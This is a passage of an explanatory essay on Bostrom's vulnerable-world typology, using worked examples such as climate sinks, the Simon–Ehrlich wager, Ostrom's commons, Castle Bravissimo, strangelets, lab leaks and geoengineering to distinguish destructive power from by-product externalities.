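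He acknowledges a flaw in the first change. In the Cambrian period, when many groups of animals first appeared, the air held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a little over three doublings of the level when he wrote, about 410. If each doubling warmed the planet by 10°C, the Cambrian would have been more than 30°C hotter than today, other things being equal, and complex life might never have evolved.

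His more realistic alternative involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were once common in refrigerators and spray cans but hardly exist in nature. They trap a great deal of heat per kilogram. Governments phased them out because they damage the ozone layer. If industry had needed far more CFCs, and their effect on the climate had been delayed and cumulative, people could not have drawn reassurance from the history of life.

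### One per cent of income

Bostrom uses another thought experiment to ask how strong an incentive it would take to cause such a disaster. In it, almost everyone can take an action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income, but if half of humanity takes it, civilization collapses. When X is zero, few people have any reason to take the action, but more people take it as X rises.

Suppose X is 1 per cent, so a person who earns 10,000 a year can save 100. In a world of 7.7 billion people, the disaster happens if 3.85 billion take the action. Nobody knows how many others will do so, but suppose every number from 40 to 60 per cent of humanity is equally likely. There are then about 1.54 billion possible totals, and one person's choice decides the outcome in only one of them.

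Refraining therefore costs 100 and has about one chance in 1.5 billion of preventing the disaster. A purely selfish person would refrain only if avoiding the disaster were worth more than 150 billion to them. If everybody refrained, however, humanity would give up 1 per cent of its income to avoid something at least as bad as losing half its income for a decade. Nearly everyone would gain from a rule against the action, but each would gain slightly more by breaking it.

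Bostrom writes that one actor's extra caution would do "basically nothing" about a Type-2b vulnerability. That caution is unlikely to change the outcome, but forgoing it still does harm in expectation. If the disaster killed 1.15 billion people, a one-in-1.54-billion chance of preventing it would save about three-quarters of a life on average. Someone who cared as much about strangers as about themselves would pay 100 for that. Actors are tempted not to because almost all of the expected harm falls on other people.

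He guesses that the X needed to tempt half of humanity is small, perhaps less than 1 per cent, because most people give so little to global charities. He admits that this evidence is imperfect, since people may sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good. Disapproval from neighbours would also matter, and people who merely fail to donate seldom face it.

Even a large increase in altruism might not help much. If people became willing to give up 2 per cent of their income instead of 1 per cent, the change would prevent a disaster only when the harmful action saved them between 1 and 2 per cent. Suppose the saving could be anything from 1 to 100 per cent of income, with each tenfold range equally likely. Doubling the sacrifice would then prevent about 15 per cent of the disasters.

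### Pollution and depletion

Pollution and depletion can both come from ordinary economic activity, but their incentives differ. Pollution fills a sink, such as a river or the atmosphere, that can absorb only so much waste. Usually nobody owns the sink, so nobody charges for using it. Depletion draws down a stock, such as copper ore or fish. Many stocks have owners, who lose money by using them up too early.

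The owner of a copper mine can sell a tonne now for a profit of 100 and earn 5 per cent interest on it at the bank. If she expects the profit to exceed 105 next year, she does better to leave the copper in the ground. When many owners expect a shortage, they hold copper back, which raises today's price. Buyers then use less, so the copper lasts longer. The economist Harold Hotelling worked out the theory in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* in 1931. In this case depletion need not be an externality, because the owner bears the cost of selling a tonne too soon.

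Fishing crews on the open sea have no such reason to wait. Suppose a tonne of fish left in the water would grow to 1.5 tonnes by next year. The sole owner of a lake would gain half a tonne by leaving it. If 100 equal boats share the fishing ground, a crew that leaves the tonne can expect to catch only 0.015 tonnes of it next year, because the other 99 boats get the rest. Each crew gains more by catching the fish now, and together they may catch so many that the population cannot recover.

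Ownership does not fully protect people in the distant future either. At 5 per cent interest, a profit of 1,000 a century from now is worth only about 8 today. An owner might therefore sell something that later generations would need far more than today's buyers do, and those generations cannot bid for it.

Burning coal uses up a limited resource and adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. If coal ran short, its price would rise and people would burn less of it, which would slow global warming. An abundant fuel can therefore be more dangerous than a scarce one, which is why Bostrom makes fossil fuels more plentiful in his worse version of climate change.

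### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bet about depletion. Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) had warned of the effects of population growth. He expected a growing population to make raw materials scarcer and more expensive. Simon thought shortages would be temporary. In Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?*, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who side with Simon, write that he expected people to respond to higher prices by using less, looking for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. He believed these responses would eventually make prices lower than before the shortage.

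Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay if they cost less. World population grew from 4.4 billion to 5.3 billion during the decade, according to Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), but the metals cost only $1,003.93 at the end. They would have had to cost about $1,574 to keep up with inflation of 57.4 per cent. Ehrlich lost and sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

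Simon may have chosen a lucky decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 bets, with an average return of 10.5 per cent. They also note that metal prices depend on recessions, cartels, speculation and political upheaval as well as scarcity. *Better lucky than good* (2022), which analyses the wager as a financial investment, finds that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chooses his portfolio carefully.

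In their Human Progress article, Pooley and Tupy extend the test to 2019 and measure prices in hours of work instead of dollars. Simon wins 54.2 per cent of these bets. He wins 69.9 per cent if they leave out years when the United States was at war, which they justify by a clause in the original contract that cancelled the bet in wartime. Their measure shows that workers can afford more metal than before. It is less useful for judging whether metal has become scarce, because rising wages can make metal cheaper in hours of work even while it becomes more expensive compared with other goods.

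The two percentages also rest on less evidence than the number of bets suggests, because the bets overlap. A bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1951 to 1961, so a century contains only about ten separate tests. The long-run record is more informative. An analyst quoted in Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* finds that the prices of the five metals are not much different from in 1900, except perhaps for chromium. Yet the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This is good evidence that rising demand need not exhaust resources that people own and trade.

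The result of Paul Ehrlich's 1980 bet on metal prices is not evidence about pollution. A copper shortage rewards anyone who finds more copper or a substitute, but a factory that stops polluting the air usually can't sell the cleaner air. James Salzman, a law professor and friend of Ehrlich, makes this argument in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026). He recalls Ehrlich admitting that he had known too little economics in 1980 to see how markets could bring metal prices down. Ehrlich also came to think that the more serious problems concerned public goods such as clean air and a stable climate, which have no market price.

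In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004. The trends, listed in full in Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, include more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the atmosphere, a smaller ocean fish catch per person, less virgin tropical forest and fewer species. Others have little connection to shared sinks or stocks, such as a wider gap between the world's richest and poorest people.

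Simon refused, saying it was like being asked to bet on the condition of an Olympic track when he wanted to bet on the athletes' performance. He preferred direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply. His objection was reasonable for some of the trends. A fall in firewood per person, for example, could mean that people had become rich enough to cook with something else.

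*Care to Wager Again?* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021) works out who would have won the 15 bets. Over the original ten years, according to the score quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and Schneider win 11, Simon wins one and three are unclear. With more recent data, Ehrlich and Schneider win nine, Simon wins three and three are unclear. Simon does much better on his own measures, where he would have lost only on skin cancer. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018. Fish consumption per person also rose, because fish farming more than made up for the fall in the wild catch.

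Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events have largely justified Simon's optimism. That is fair for human welfare so far, but it is a weaker guide to the danger from a sink that is still filling, because people can live longer and eat better every year until it overflows.

### How small flows cause sudden harm

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A shared sink absorbs 100 units of waste a year. Its users begin by emitting 100 units a year, but their emissions grow by 2 per cent a year, and whatever the sink cannot absorb stays in it. The accumulated waste does no harm until it reaches 1,000 units, when the sink fails.

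| Year | Emissions that year | Waste the sink could not absorb that year | Accumulated waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 22 | 117 |
| 20 | 149 | 49 | 478 |
| 21 | 152 | 52 | 530 |
| 29 | 178 | 78 | 1,057 |

The accumulated waste takes 21 years to pass half the danger level and only eight more to pass the full level. If the users noticed the problem in year 21 and took ten years to agree on a response, they would be too late.

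If they held emissions at the level of year 21, the sink would still gain about 52 units of waste a year, and its failure would be delayed only from year 29 to year 31. To stop the waste from accumulating, they would have to cut emissions by about a third, back to 100.

A delay between cause and effect makes things worse. Suppose the waste starts causing harm 20 years after it passes 1,000 units. People first see harm in year 49, when almost 3,500 units have accumulated. Even if they stopped all emissions immediately, the sink would need about 25 years to bring the waste back below 1,000.

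One user can do almost nothing to change this. If a billion people shared the emissions equally, a person who emitted nothing for the whole 29 years would delay the failure by less than two seconds.

Depletion can be just as sudden. For example, a fishing ground might support up to 1,000 tonnes of fish, with the stock growing fastest at 500 tonnes, when it adds 100 tonnes a year. If the fleet starts at that level and catches 105 tonnes a year, 5 per cent more than the fish can replace, the stock falls slowly at first. The decline then speeds up, because fewer fish produce fewer young while the fleet still catches 105 tonnes a year. In a standard model of population growth, the stock takes about 24 years to fall from 500 tonnes to 300, and then disappears in another six or seven. The annual catch stays the same until the end, so catch figures alone would not reveal the decline.

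These examples are simpler than the real world. Oceans and forests do not absorb a fixed amount of carbon dioxide each year, fishing fleets usually catch less as fish become scarce, and scientists disagree about where the climate's dangerous thresholds are. Many kinds of pollution do gradual damage without a threshold, which gives people more warning and more time to respond. But the calculations show why Bostrom includes a long quiet period followed by an abrupt rise in temperature. During the quiet period, users may foresee the harm and ignore it (a commons risk) or not know it is coming (a latent risk).

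### Hardin and Ostrom

The best-known argument that people will ruin a shared resource is Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay in *Science*, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Hardin, a biologist, imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the profit from selling it, but everybody who uses the pasture shares the cost of the lost grass. Suppose the extra animal brings its owner 100 and costs the ten herdsmen 150 between them. The owner bears only 15 of that cost, so he gains 85, while the group as a whole loses 50. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they keep adding animals until the pasture is bare.

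Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, since people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. He thought private property could protect a pasture, but nobody can easily fence off the air, so polluters would need to face laws or taxes. He rejected appeals to conscience, partly because people who ignored them would profit at the expense of those who listened. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The essay was mainly about population growth, and he used the same reasoning to argue that people should not be free to have as many children as they liked.

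The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that users often avoid this tragedy. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects cases in which people managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for long periods, sometimes for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, so nobody could profit by bringing in extra animals for the season. Villagers could easily check whether their neighbours obeyed the rule, because they could see how much winter hay each had.

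Farmers on the irrigated land around Valencia, Spain, take turns using the water. The farmer next in line has good reason to make sure the previous one stops on time. A court of elected farmers has settled disputes there for centuries. Ostrom found similar features in many of the arrangements that lasted. Their members knew who was entitled to use the resource, helped make the rules and watched each other with little effort. Punishments started small and became heavier for repeat offenders.

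Ostrom also described failures, including fisheries on the Turkish coast whose users had failed to limit their numbers. Her evidence refutes the claim that people must ruin a commons unless the state takes it over or someone makes it private property, though it does not show that they always govern one well. Hardin later accepted part of this criticism, saying that he should have written about the tragedy of the "unmanaged" commons.

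The successes Ostrom documented are harder to repeat with a danger that threatens the whole world. The cases she studied in detail each involved between 50 and 15,000 users within one country. Villagers who broke the rules had to go on living beside the people they had cheated. Billions of people use the atmosphere, and most of them will never meet. Nobody can shut a polluter out of the atmosphere the way Törbel could keep a stranger's cow off its pasture.

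Numbers alone do not make cooperation impossible, though. There are only about 200 states, many of the groups Ostrom studied had more members than that, and a state can set rules for the millions of people inside its borders. The greater difficulty is that no higher authority can force a state to join in. Bostrom expects some states to let others bear the cost of cutting emissions, but he also notes that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on CFCs, dealt successfully with damage to the ozone layer. In a 2009 paper on climate change, Ostrom argued that cities and regions need not wait for a global treaty, because some ways of cutting emissions also have local benefits such as cleaner air.

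### Thirty-two companies

The Montreal Protocol could work partly because a fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Fossil-fuel production is also relatively concentrated, although billions of people use the fuels. Carbon Majors, a database run by the British think tank InfluenceMap, traces emissions to the largest producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that, according to the database's latest update, 32 companies accounted for more than half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024. In 2023, it took 36 companies to reach half.

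Carbon Pulse's *32 companies linked to over half of global fossil fuel and cement* (2026) reports that governments owned all or most of each of the ten largest producers, which together accounted for more than a quarter of emissions. Saudi Aramco was the largest state-controlled emitter and ExxonMobil the largest investor-owned one, according to the Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world’s CO2 emissions*.

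These figures seem to contradict the premise that each contributor to a Type-2b vulnerability is insignificant. The ten largest companies account for an average of more than 2.5 per cent each of the world's fossil emissions, hundreds of millions of times the share of one person in 7.7 billion.

However, the companies' customers emit much of that carbon. The Carbon Majors (2024) launch report explains that the database counts emissions from burning the products a company sells as well as from its own operations. When a commuter in Germany burns petrol made from Saudi oil, the database attributes the carbon dioxide to Saudi Aramco, though a count by consumer could attribute it to the commuter. The supply of fossil fuel is concentrated, but billions of people create the demand for it because they want heat, transport and electricity.

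If one company stopped producing, other producers would therefore sell more. Suppose a company supplies 4 per cent of the world's fossil carbon, and its rivals replace half of that after it closes. World emissions then fall by 2 per cent. In the earlier example of the sink, a lasting 2 per cent cut would not prevent failure but would postpone it from year 29 to year 30. That delay is far longer than the two seconds one user could gain.

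Climate change therefore remains closer to Type-2b than to Type-2a. The governments that own the largest producers also face the herdsman's incentive. A state that closed its oil company would lose the company's revenue, while the benefit of a cooler climate would go mostly to other countries. Negotiating with 32 companies, or with the governments behind them, would still be far easier than negotiating with billions of drivers. If the companies all agreed to produce less, fuel would become more expensive and people would burn less of it. But higher prices would also reward any producer that broke the agreement or stayed outside it.

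## Cases that fit both kinds or neither

Oil companies are hard to classify because a few producers supply the fuel that billions of people burn. Some other dangers are even harder to classify, because a single laboratory or government could cause a catastrophe without meaning to hurt anyone, and most of the damage from a deliberate attack could be unintended.

### Three tests

The engineered virus and the burning of fuel differ in three ways, and each difference can serve as a test:

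- The by-product test asks what part the harm plays in the activity. Harm is a by-product if it is neither the purpose of the activity nor a means to that purpose. Terrorists release a virus in order to kill people, but a warmer climate does nothing to get a driver to work.
- The numbers test asks how many actors it takes to cause the catastrophe. A small group can release a virus, while dangerous warming takes billions of people.
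- The intention test asks whether anyone sets out to hurt people. The terrorists do and the drivers do not.

A simple way to apply the by-product test is to imagine the same activity without the harm. Drivers would be just as happy with their cars if carbon dioxide vanished as it left the exhaust pipe, but the terrorists would have failed if their virus had turned out to be harmless.

Two people who agree on every fact about a danger can still classify it differently if they use different tests. The three tests are easy to treat as one because they all separate the virus from the fuel.

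### Castle Bravissimo

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history and wondered whether it might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The report on these calculations still called for more work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed the prediction.

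American scientists were less accurate in predicting the force of a later bomb. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they calculated that it would explode with the force of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The bomb contained two isotopes of lithium, and they assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute. But the lithium-7 released even more energy, and the explosion reached 15 megatons, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

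Bostrom combines the two episodes in a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere and this was as easy to overlook as the lithium-7 reaction. Life on Earth would then have ended in 1945.

In another version, the scientists know about the danger. Their calculations give a 1 per cent chance that the first test will kill everyone, and it would take ten more years of study to find out whether it really would. The project's leaders would presumably want humanity to wait. But they would also fear that Germany was building a bomb, and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk. (He might have been more cautious than they thought. An account by Albert Speer, his armaments minister, suggests that talk of a runaway reaction may have dampened his interest in the bomb.)

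Rivalry could push them into the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the American leaders count the end of life as a loss of 1,000 and a Nazi nuclear monopoly as a loss of 50. Testing the bomb has an expected loss of 10. If they wait, Germany tests first with probability g. The German test would carry the same risk of ignition, so waiting has an expected loss of g × (10 + 50), or 60g. Testing is the better choice if g is more than one in six. Yet if both countries could trust each other to wait for the ten years, neither would face any loss in that time.

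The danger here is a risk externality. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all equals 23 million expected deaths. People in neutral Sweden would have faced the same risk as Americans, without having a say in the decision or gaining a bomb.

This version of Castle Bravissimo resembles the burning of fuel under the by-product and intention tests, because nobody wants the atmosphere to ignite and its ignition would not help anyone win the war. It resembles the virus under the numbers test, because one government is enough to cause the catastrophe. Bostrom classifies it as Type-2a, alongside the safe first strike, because rivalry gives the government a reason to run the risk. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could take the same form. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it was safe and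 losing the lead to somebody more reckless.

### Surprising strangelets

A powerful actor might also cause a disaster without pressure from a rival. Bostrom defines a Type-0 vulnerability as a technology with a hidden risk, such that its discovery leads by default to "inadvertent civilizational devastation". Inadvertence alone does not identify a Type-0 case, since nobody means to ignite the atmosphere in Castle Bravissimo either. Bostrom therefore asks whether the people in charge would still have gone ahead if they had been able to coordinate. In a Type-0 case they would, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the harms.

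The 1 per cent version of Castle Bravissimo fails this requirement, because a coordinated world would probably have waited ten years. The version in which the scientists overlook the danger is less clear. Their mistake might be bad luck, or they might have checked their calculations more thoroughly if they had not been at war.

Bostrom's clearer example is an accident in a physics experiment. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the quarks found in ordinary atoms. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, New York, some people worried that it might create a strangelet that would convert the matter around it, and eventually the whole planet, into strange matter.

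*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that a collider could start a strangelet chain reaction only if several things were true at once. Strangelets would have to exist, which is conceivable, and form reasonably stable lumps, which is unlikely. A strangelet that decayed quickly would vanish before it could start a chain reaction. Strangelets would also need a negative electric charge, since positively charged ones would be harmless, but theory strongly favours a positive charge. Finally, the collider would have to be able to make them, which is exceedingly unlikely.

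*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the danger. Rees also points out that cosmic rays often collide in the Galaxy with much more energy than particles in an accelerator, and that they have struck white dwarfs and neutron stars without turning them into strangelets. RHIC has since operated without such a disaster. According to the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), RHIC's data strengthened the case that the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, could not produce strangelets either.

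The safety arguments might still contain a mistake. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) looked for ways the evidence from nature could fail to rule out a disaster. He found some, though they did not affect the separate theoretical reasons for thinking the collider safe. He also noted that the reviewers had come to accept that strangelets with particular unfortunate properties would escape all the limits based on observation.

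Frank Wilczek, one of the RHIC reviewers, argued that existing accelerators could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined his theoretical assumptions. The conclusion that the accelerators were safe still held because it did not depend on that argument alone. The 2008 review found that stable black holes either would have destroyed stars and planets that still exist or would grow too slowly to matter during the lifetime of the solar system.

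Even a small chance that a safety study is wrong can make up most of the risk. Suppose a study puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case the real chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than the study's figure. Rees thinks the public might reasonably demand odds better than one in a billion, or even one in a trillion, before allowing an experiment that could destroy the Earth, but he would be uncomfortable telling a congressional committee that his chance of being wrong was that low.

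A world government that trusted the reviewers would probably have approved the collider, so a strangelet disaster would count as Type-0. Bostrom admits that even this example does not fit the type perfectly, because officials who fund physics may value scientific curiosity more than taxpayers do, and countries may build accelerators for prestige.

The strangelet and the known 1 per cent risk have the same results on all three tests. In both cases the harm is a by-product, one actor is enough to cause it, and nobody intends it. They differ only on the question about coordination, and that difference affects what would help. A treaty between rivals could have delayed a bomb test that both sides feared, but it would not have stopped an experiment that everybody thought was safe. A better safety review might have stopped the experiment.

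A Type-0 disaster also fits neither of the two main kinds of danger well. No actor wants to use the technology destructively. The physicists would be among the first to die, and they leave out this cost because they do not know about it, not because it falls on others.

### Nuclear winter

A nuclear war might kill most of its victims in countries that took no part in it. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Rees writes that an all-out war between the superpowers would have devastated Europe and North America, and that the rest of the world would have suffered this "nuclear winter".

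The intention test and the by-product test give different answers for nuclear winter. The governments that launch the missiles mean to do enormous harm, but the soot from the burning cities contributes nothing to their plans. Suppose the explosions killed 200 million people in the warring countries and the failed harvests killed a billion elsewhere. The total would pass Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, but the explosions would account for only a sixth of the deaths.

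Nuclear winter, a by-product of nuclear war, is not simply a danger from destructive power, because it changes who is at risk. A country with no enemies and no nuclear weapons would be fairly safe from the explosions, but it could still starve. Even so, nobody would suffer a nuclear winter without nuclear weapons, which is a good reason for a government to concentrate on preventing war.

The incentive to strike first also depends on whether the attacker shares the harm. In the earlier game between two states without a secure second strike, a state that struck while its rival waited lost only 10. Suppose nuclear winter adds 50 to the attacker's loss, and no state can lose more than 100. A state that strikes now loses 60 if its rival waits and 100 if its rival also strikes, while a state that waits loses nothing if its rival waits and 100 if its rival strikes. Striking is therefore never the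 better choice, however likely an enemy attack seems.

The harm a nuclear winter would do to the attacker is not an externality, and fear of it could help prevent war. But it can only deter leaders who take it into account, and most Cold War planners did not. Bostrom notes that even without a nuclear winter, a successful first strike would spread fallout over the attacker's allies and cause a worldwide depression. The attacker would still be much better off than the target.

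### A pathogen escapes from a laboratory

Poorly maintained drains at Pirbright in England caused a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle and other livestock. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) use the outbreak in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* to show who pays for this kind of accident. The government paid for the compulsory slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers faced higher food prices. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party was negligent.

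A pandemic that started in the same way would count as destructive power by the numbers test, which Rees relies on, because one laboratory is enough to cause it. By the other two tests, the escaped virus is closer to a negative externality such as factory smoke, because the researchers do not want it to escape and their experiments would be just as useful if it stayed inside.

The risk of a laboratory starting a pandemic also resembles factory smoke in its incentives. Suppose a laboratory owns assets worth $1 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 million a year. But the laboratory can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $1,000 a year. A safety system that halved the risk would be worth $5 million a year to the world but at most $500 a year to the laboratory.

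Clear legal liability would not fully solve this problem, because a court cannot collect $10 trillion from a university. Farquhar and colleagues note that many universities insure themselves with their own funds, which would not cover a catastrophe. Commercial insurers could pay much more, but even the companies that insure the insurers could not bear the full cost of a global pandemic.

The numbers test is harder to apply than it looks. One laboratory can start a pandemic, but many laboratories may contribute to the risk. If each of a thousand laboratories has a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disastrous escape, the total chance is about one in 1,000 a year, or about 5 per cent over 50 years. Closing one laboratory would remove only a thousandth of the risk, so its director could argue, much as a driver might about one car, that it makes almost no difference.

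The danger of igniting the atmosphere would not have accumulated with each test. The 1 per cent figure described uncertainty about the laws of physics, so nearly all of the risk lay in the first test. If the air did not ignite, a second bomb of the same kind could have been tested with much more confidence. Drains and filters, by contrast, can fail in any year, even if they worked perfectly the year before.

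It is hard to say whether coordinated actors would go ahead with the most dangerous experiments. After the influenza research that Rees describes, the US government paused funding for such work and commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to weigh its risks and benefits. The firm quantified the risks but could describe the benefits only in words. If the benefits are large, a well-coordinated world might accept some chance of the virus escaping. If they are small, the experiments continue mainly because the public bears most of the risk while the researchers get the credit, and the case is closer to Type-2a than to Type-0.

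### The free-driver problem

Climate change results from the actions of billions of people, but one country might be able to cool the planet by itself. Solar geoengineering would do this by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere to block about 1 per cent of incoming sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did something similar, and lowered the average surface temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or two.

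The economist Martin Weitzman regarded cooling the planet with particles as nearly the opposite of the usual problem with emissions. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to be a free rider and let others pay, and the world does too little. Cooling with particles might cost only around $8 billion a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) calls such a country a "free driver". It can set the temperature for everybody, and the world may end up with too much cooling. Rees fears that even a single corporation or individual might be able to afford it.

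Suppose five countries want to cool the planet by 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C. Each can add particles to the atmosphere, but none can remove those that another country has added, so the last country will keep adding them until the planet has cooled by 1.5°C. If each degree too much does a country three units of harm and each degree too little does it one, the total harm is 13.5 units. It would be only 3 units with no geoengineering, and 2.8 with 0.2°C of cooling, which is the best amount for the group.

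Weitzman proposes a vote in which more cooling requires a supermajority. In his simplified model, the right majority depends on how much worse too much cooling is than too little. If too much is three times as bad, a proposal needs 75 per cent support. Four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 0.2°C, but only three would vote to go further, so the process would stop at the best amount. Weitzman thinks this could be easier to agree on than cuts in emissions, because countries do not have to divide up a large bill. He admits that the model is very abstract. The eager country would also have to obey a vote it had lost, even though it could ignore the result.

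Geoengineering would have side-effects. The particles could damage the ozone layer and change regional weather. They would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic, and countries that felt safer might do less to cut emissions. Rees expects the suppressed warming to return "with a vengeance" if a war or an economic collapse interrupted the flights. Weitzman worries that disputes over the temperature could lead to conflict between states.

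All of this harm is a by-product, and the country that causes it may only be trying to save its people from famine. In those respects geoengineering resembles the emissions it is meant to counteract. But a single state could cause the harm, as with a nuclear first strike. The same aircraft could also serve as a weapon, of the kind von Neumann feared in 1955, if a government used them to ruin an enemy's harvests. The effects on that enemy might be the same, but they would be intended.

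### Whether every existential risk is an externality

A sceptic could argue that these cases are difficult only because the distinction is confused. The strongest version of this argument has two premises:

1. An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on third parties.
2. An existential catastrophe would fall mostly on third parties, including people who have not yet been born.

It follows that every existential risk people create is an externality. The sceptic concludes that destructive power is one more example and does not need a category of its own.

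Some economists have defined externalities broadly enough to support the first premise. Econlib's *Externalities Handle with Great Care* quotes Jean-Jacques Laffont's definition, which includes any effect of consumption or production on third parties that does not work through prices. The article objects that people can stretch such a definition to cover almost anything, and mentions a reader who called gun murders an externality of the US constitutional right to bear arms.

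The second premise is also plausible. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, calls extinction "the ultimate market failure", since most of the people with a stake in preventing it do not exist yet. They cannot vote, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone living today to be careful. The premise would also hold on the person-affecting view, accepted by some philosophers, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On a strict version of that view, people who never come into existence lose nothing, but a terrorist who killed everyone alive would still harm billions of people besides himself.

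The argument shows that all these risks are externalities in the broad sense, but destructive power may still need its own category unless all externalities work in the same way. The factory owner in the earlier example pollutes because he leaves his neighbours' losses out of his accounts, so he would stop if he had to pay for the damage. A terrorist wants his victims to die, and a more accurate estimate of the damage might encourage him.

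A defender of the distinction therefore needs a narrower notion than harm to third parties. In *The Economics of Disamenity*, Mishan (1974) requires an external effect to be produced "only incidentally" in pursuit of a legitimate activity, and to be outside the control of the people affected. This definition covers the smoke and excludes the murder. It would also exclude nuclear winter, since few people would call the destruction of cities a legitimate activity. Without the word "legitimate", the definition is close to the idea of by-product harm.

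The reply works, but the sceptic has not misused the word "externality", and the broad sense is useful for some purposes. Mishan himself accepts that definitions are "in the last resort, arbitrary", and that people keep the ones that help them communicate and analyse. Everyone benefits when a government prevents a catastrophe, whether by stopping a terrorist or cutting emissions, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. For this reason, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), an Oxford research centre, describes reducing disaster risk in general as a global public good.

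Destructive power can begin as a by-product. A company that sells equipment for making DNA does not intend to cause a pandemic, but one customer in a million might use the equipment to build a weapon. The attack would be deliberate, but for the company it would be an unwanted side-effect of sales. The Treasury lecture describes a similar "innovation externality" in biotechnology and AI. Developers profit from more powerful technology and bear only a fraction of the danger, while many of the benefits of better defences go to their rivals and to later generations. Charging the company for the risk might make it check its customers, even if the charge would not deter an attacker.

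Under the narrower notion, by-product harm also need not involve large numbers of people. The bomb test, the strangelet, the escaped virus and the geoengineering scheme all threaten by-product harm, as fuel does, but each needs only one actor. How many people must change their behaviour is therefore a separate question. In the table, the by-product column refers to the harm that would devastate civilization, and the last column gives the answer to Bostrom's question about coordination.

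| Case | Is the harm a by-product? | How many actors are enough? | Does anyone intend harm? | Would coordinated actors go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release a virus | No | One small group | Yes | No |
| People burn fossil fuels | Yes | Billions of users | No | Yes, but they would burn less |
| Bomb test with a known 1% risk of ignition | Yes | One government | No | Probably not |
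| Strangelet accident | Yes | One laboratory | No | Yes, by mistake |
| Nuclear winter | Yes | One or two governments | Yes, but not the winter | No |
| Pathogen escapes from a laboratory | Yes | One laboratory, though many add to the risk | No | Depends on the disputed benefits |
| Solar geoengineering | Yes | One state | No | Perhaps, with less cooling |

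## Taxonomies that sort risks by cause

Several researchers have published lists that sort catastrophes by cause. These lists generally put a terrorist releasing a virus and a driver burning fuel in different classes. Because they use different criteria, they classify some cases differently, such as a laboratory accident or a nuclear war.

### Capability and incentive

Bostrom's typology mainly divides dangers by whether they come from what people can do or from what they have reason to do, rather than by whether they involve destructive power or side-effects. Type-1 vulnerabilities, such as "easy nukes", come from what people can do. In a Type-2 vulnerability, mass destruction may be as difficult as ever, but ordinary motives now favour actions that lead to it.

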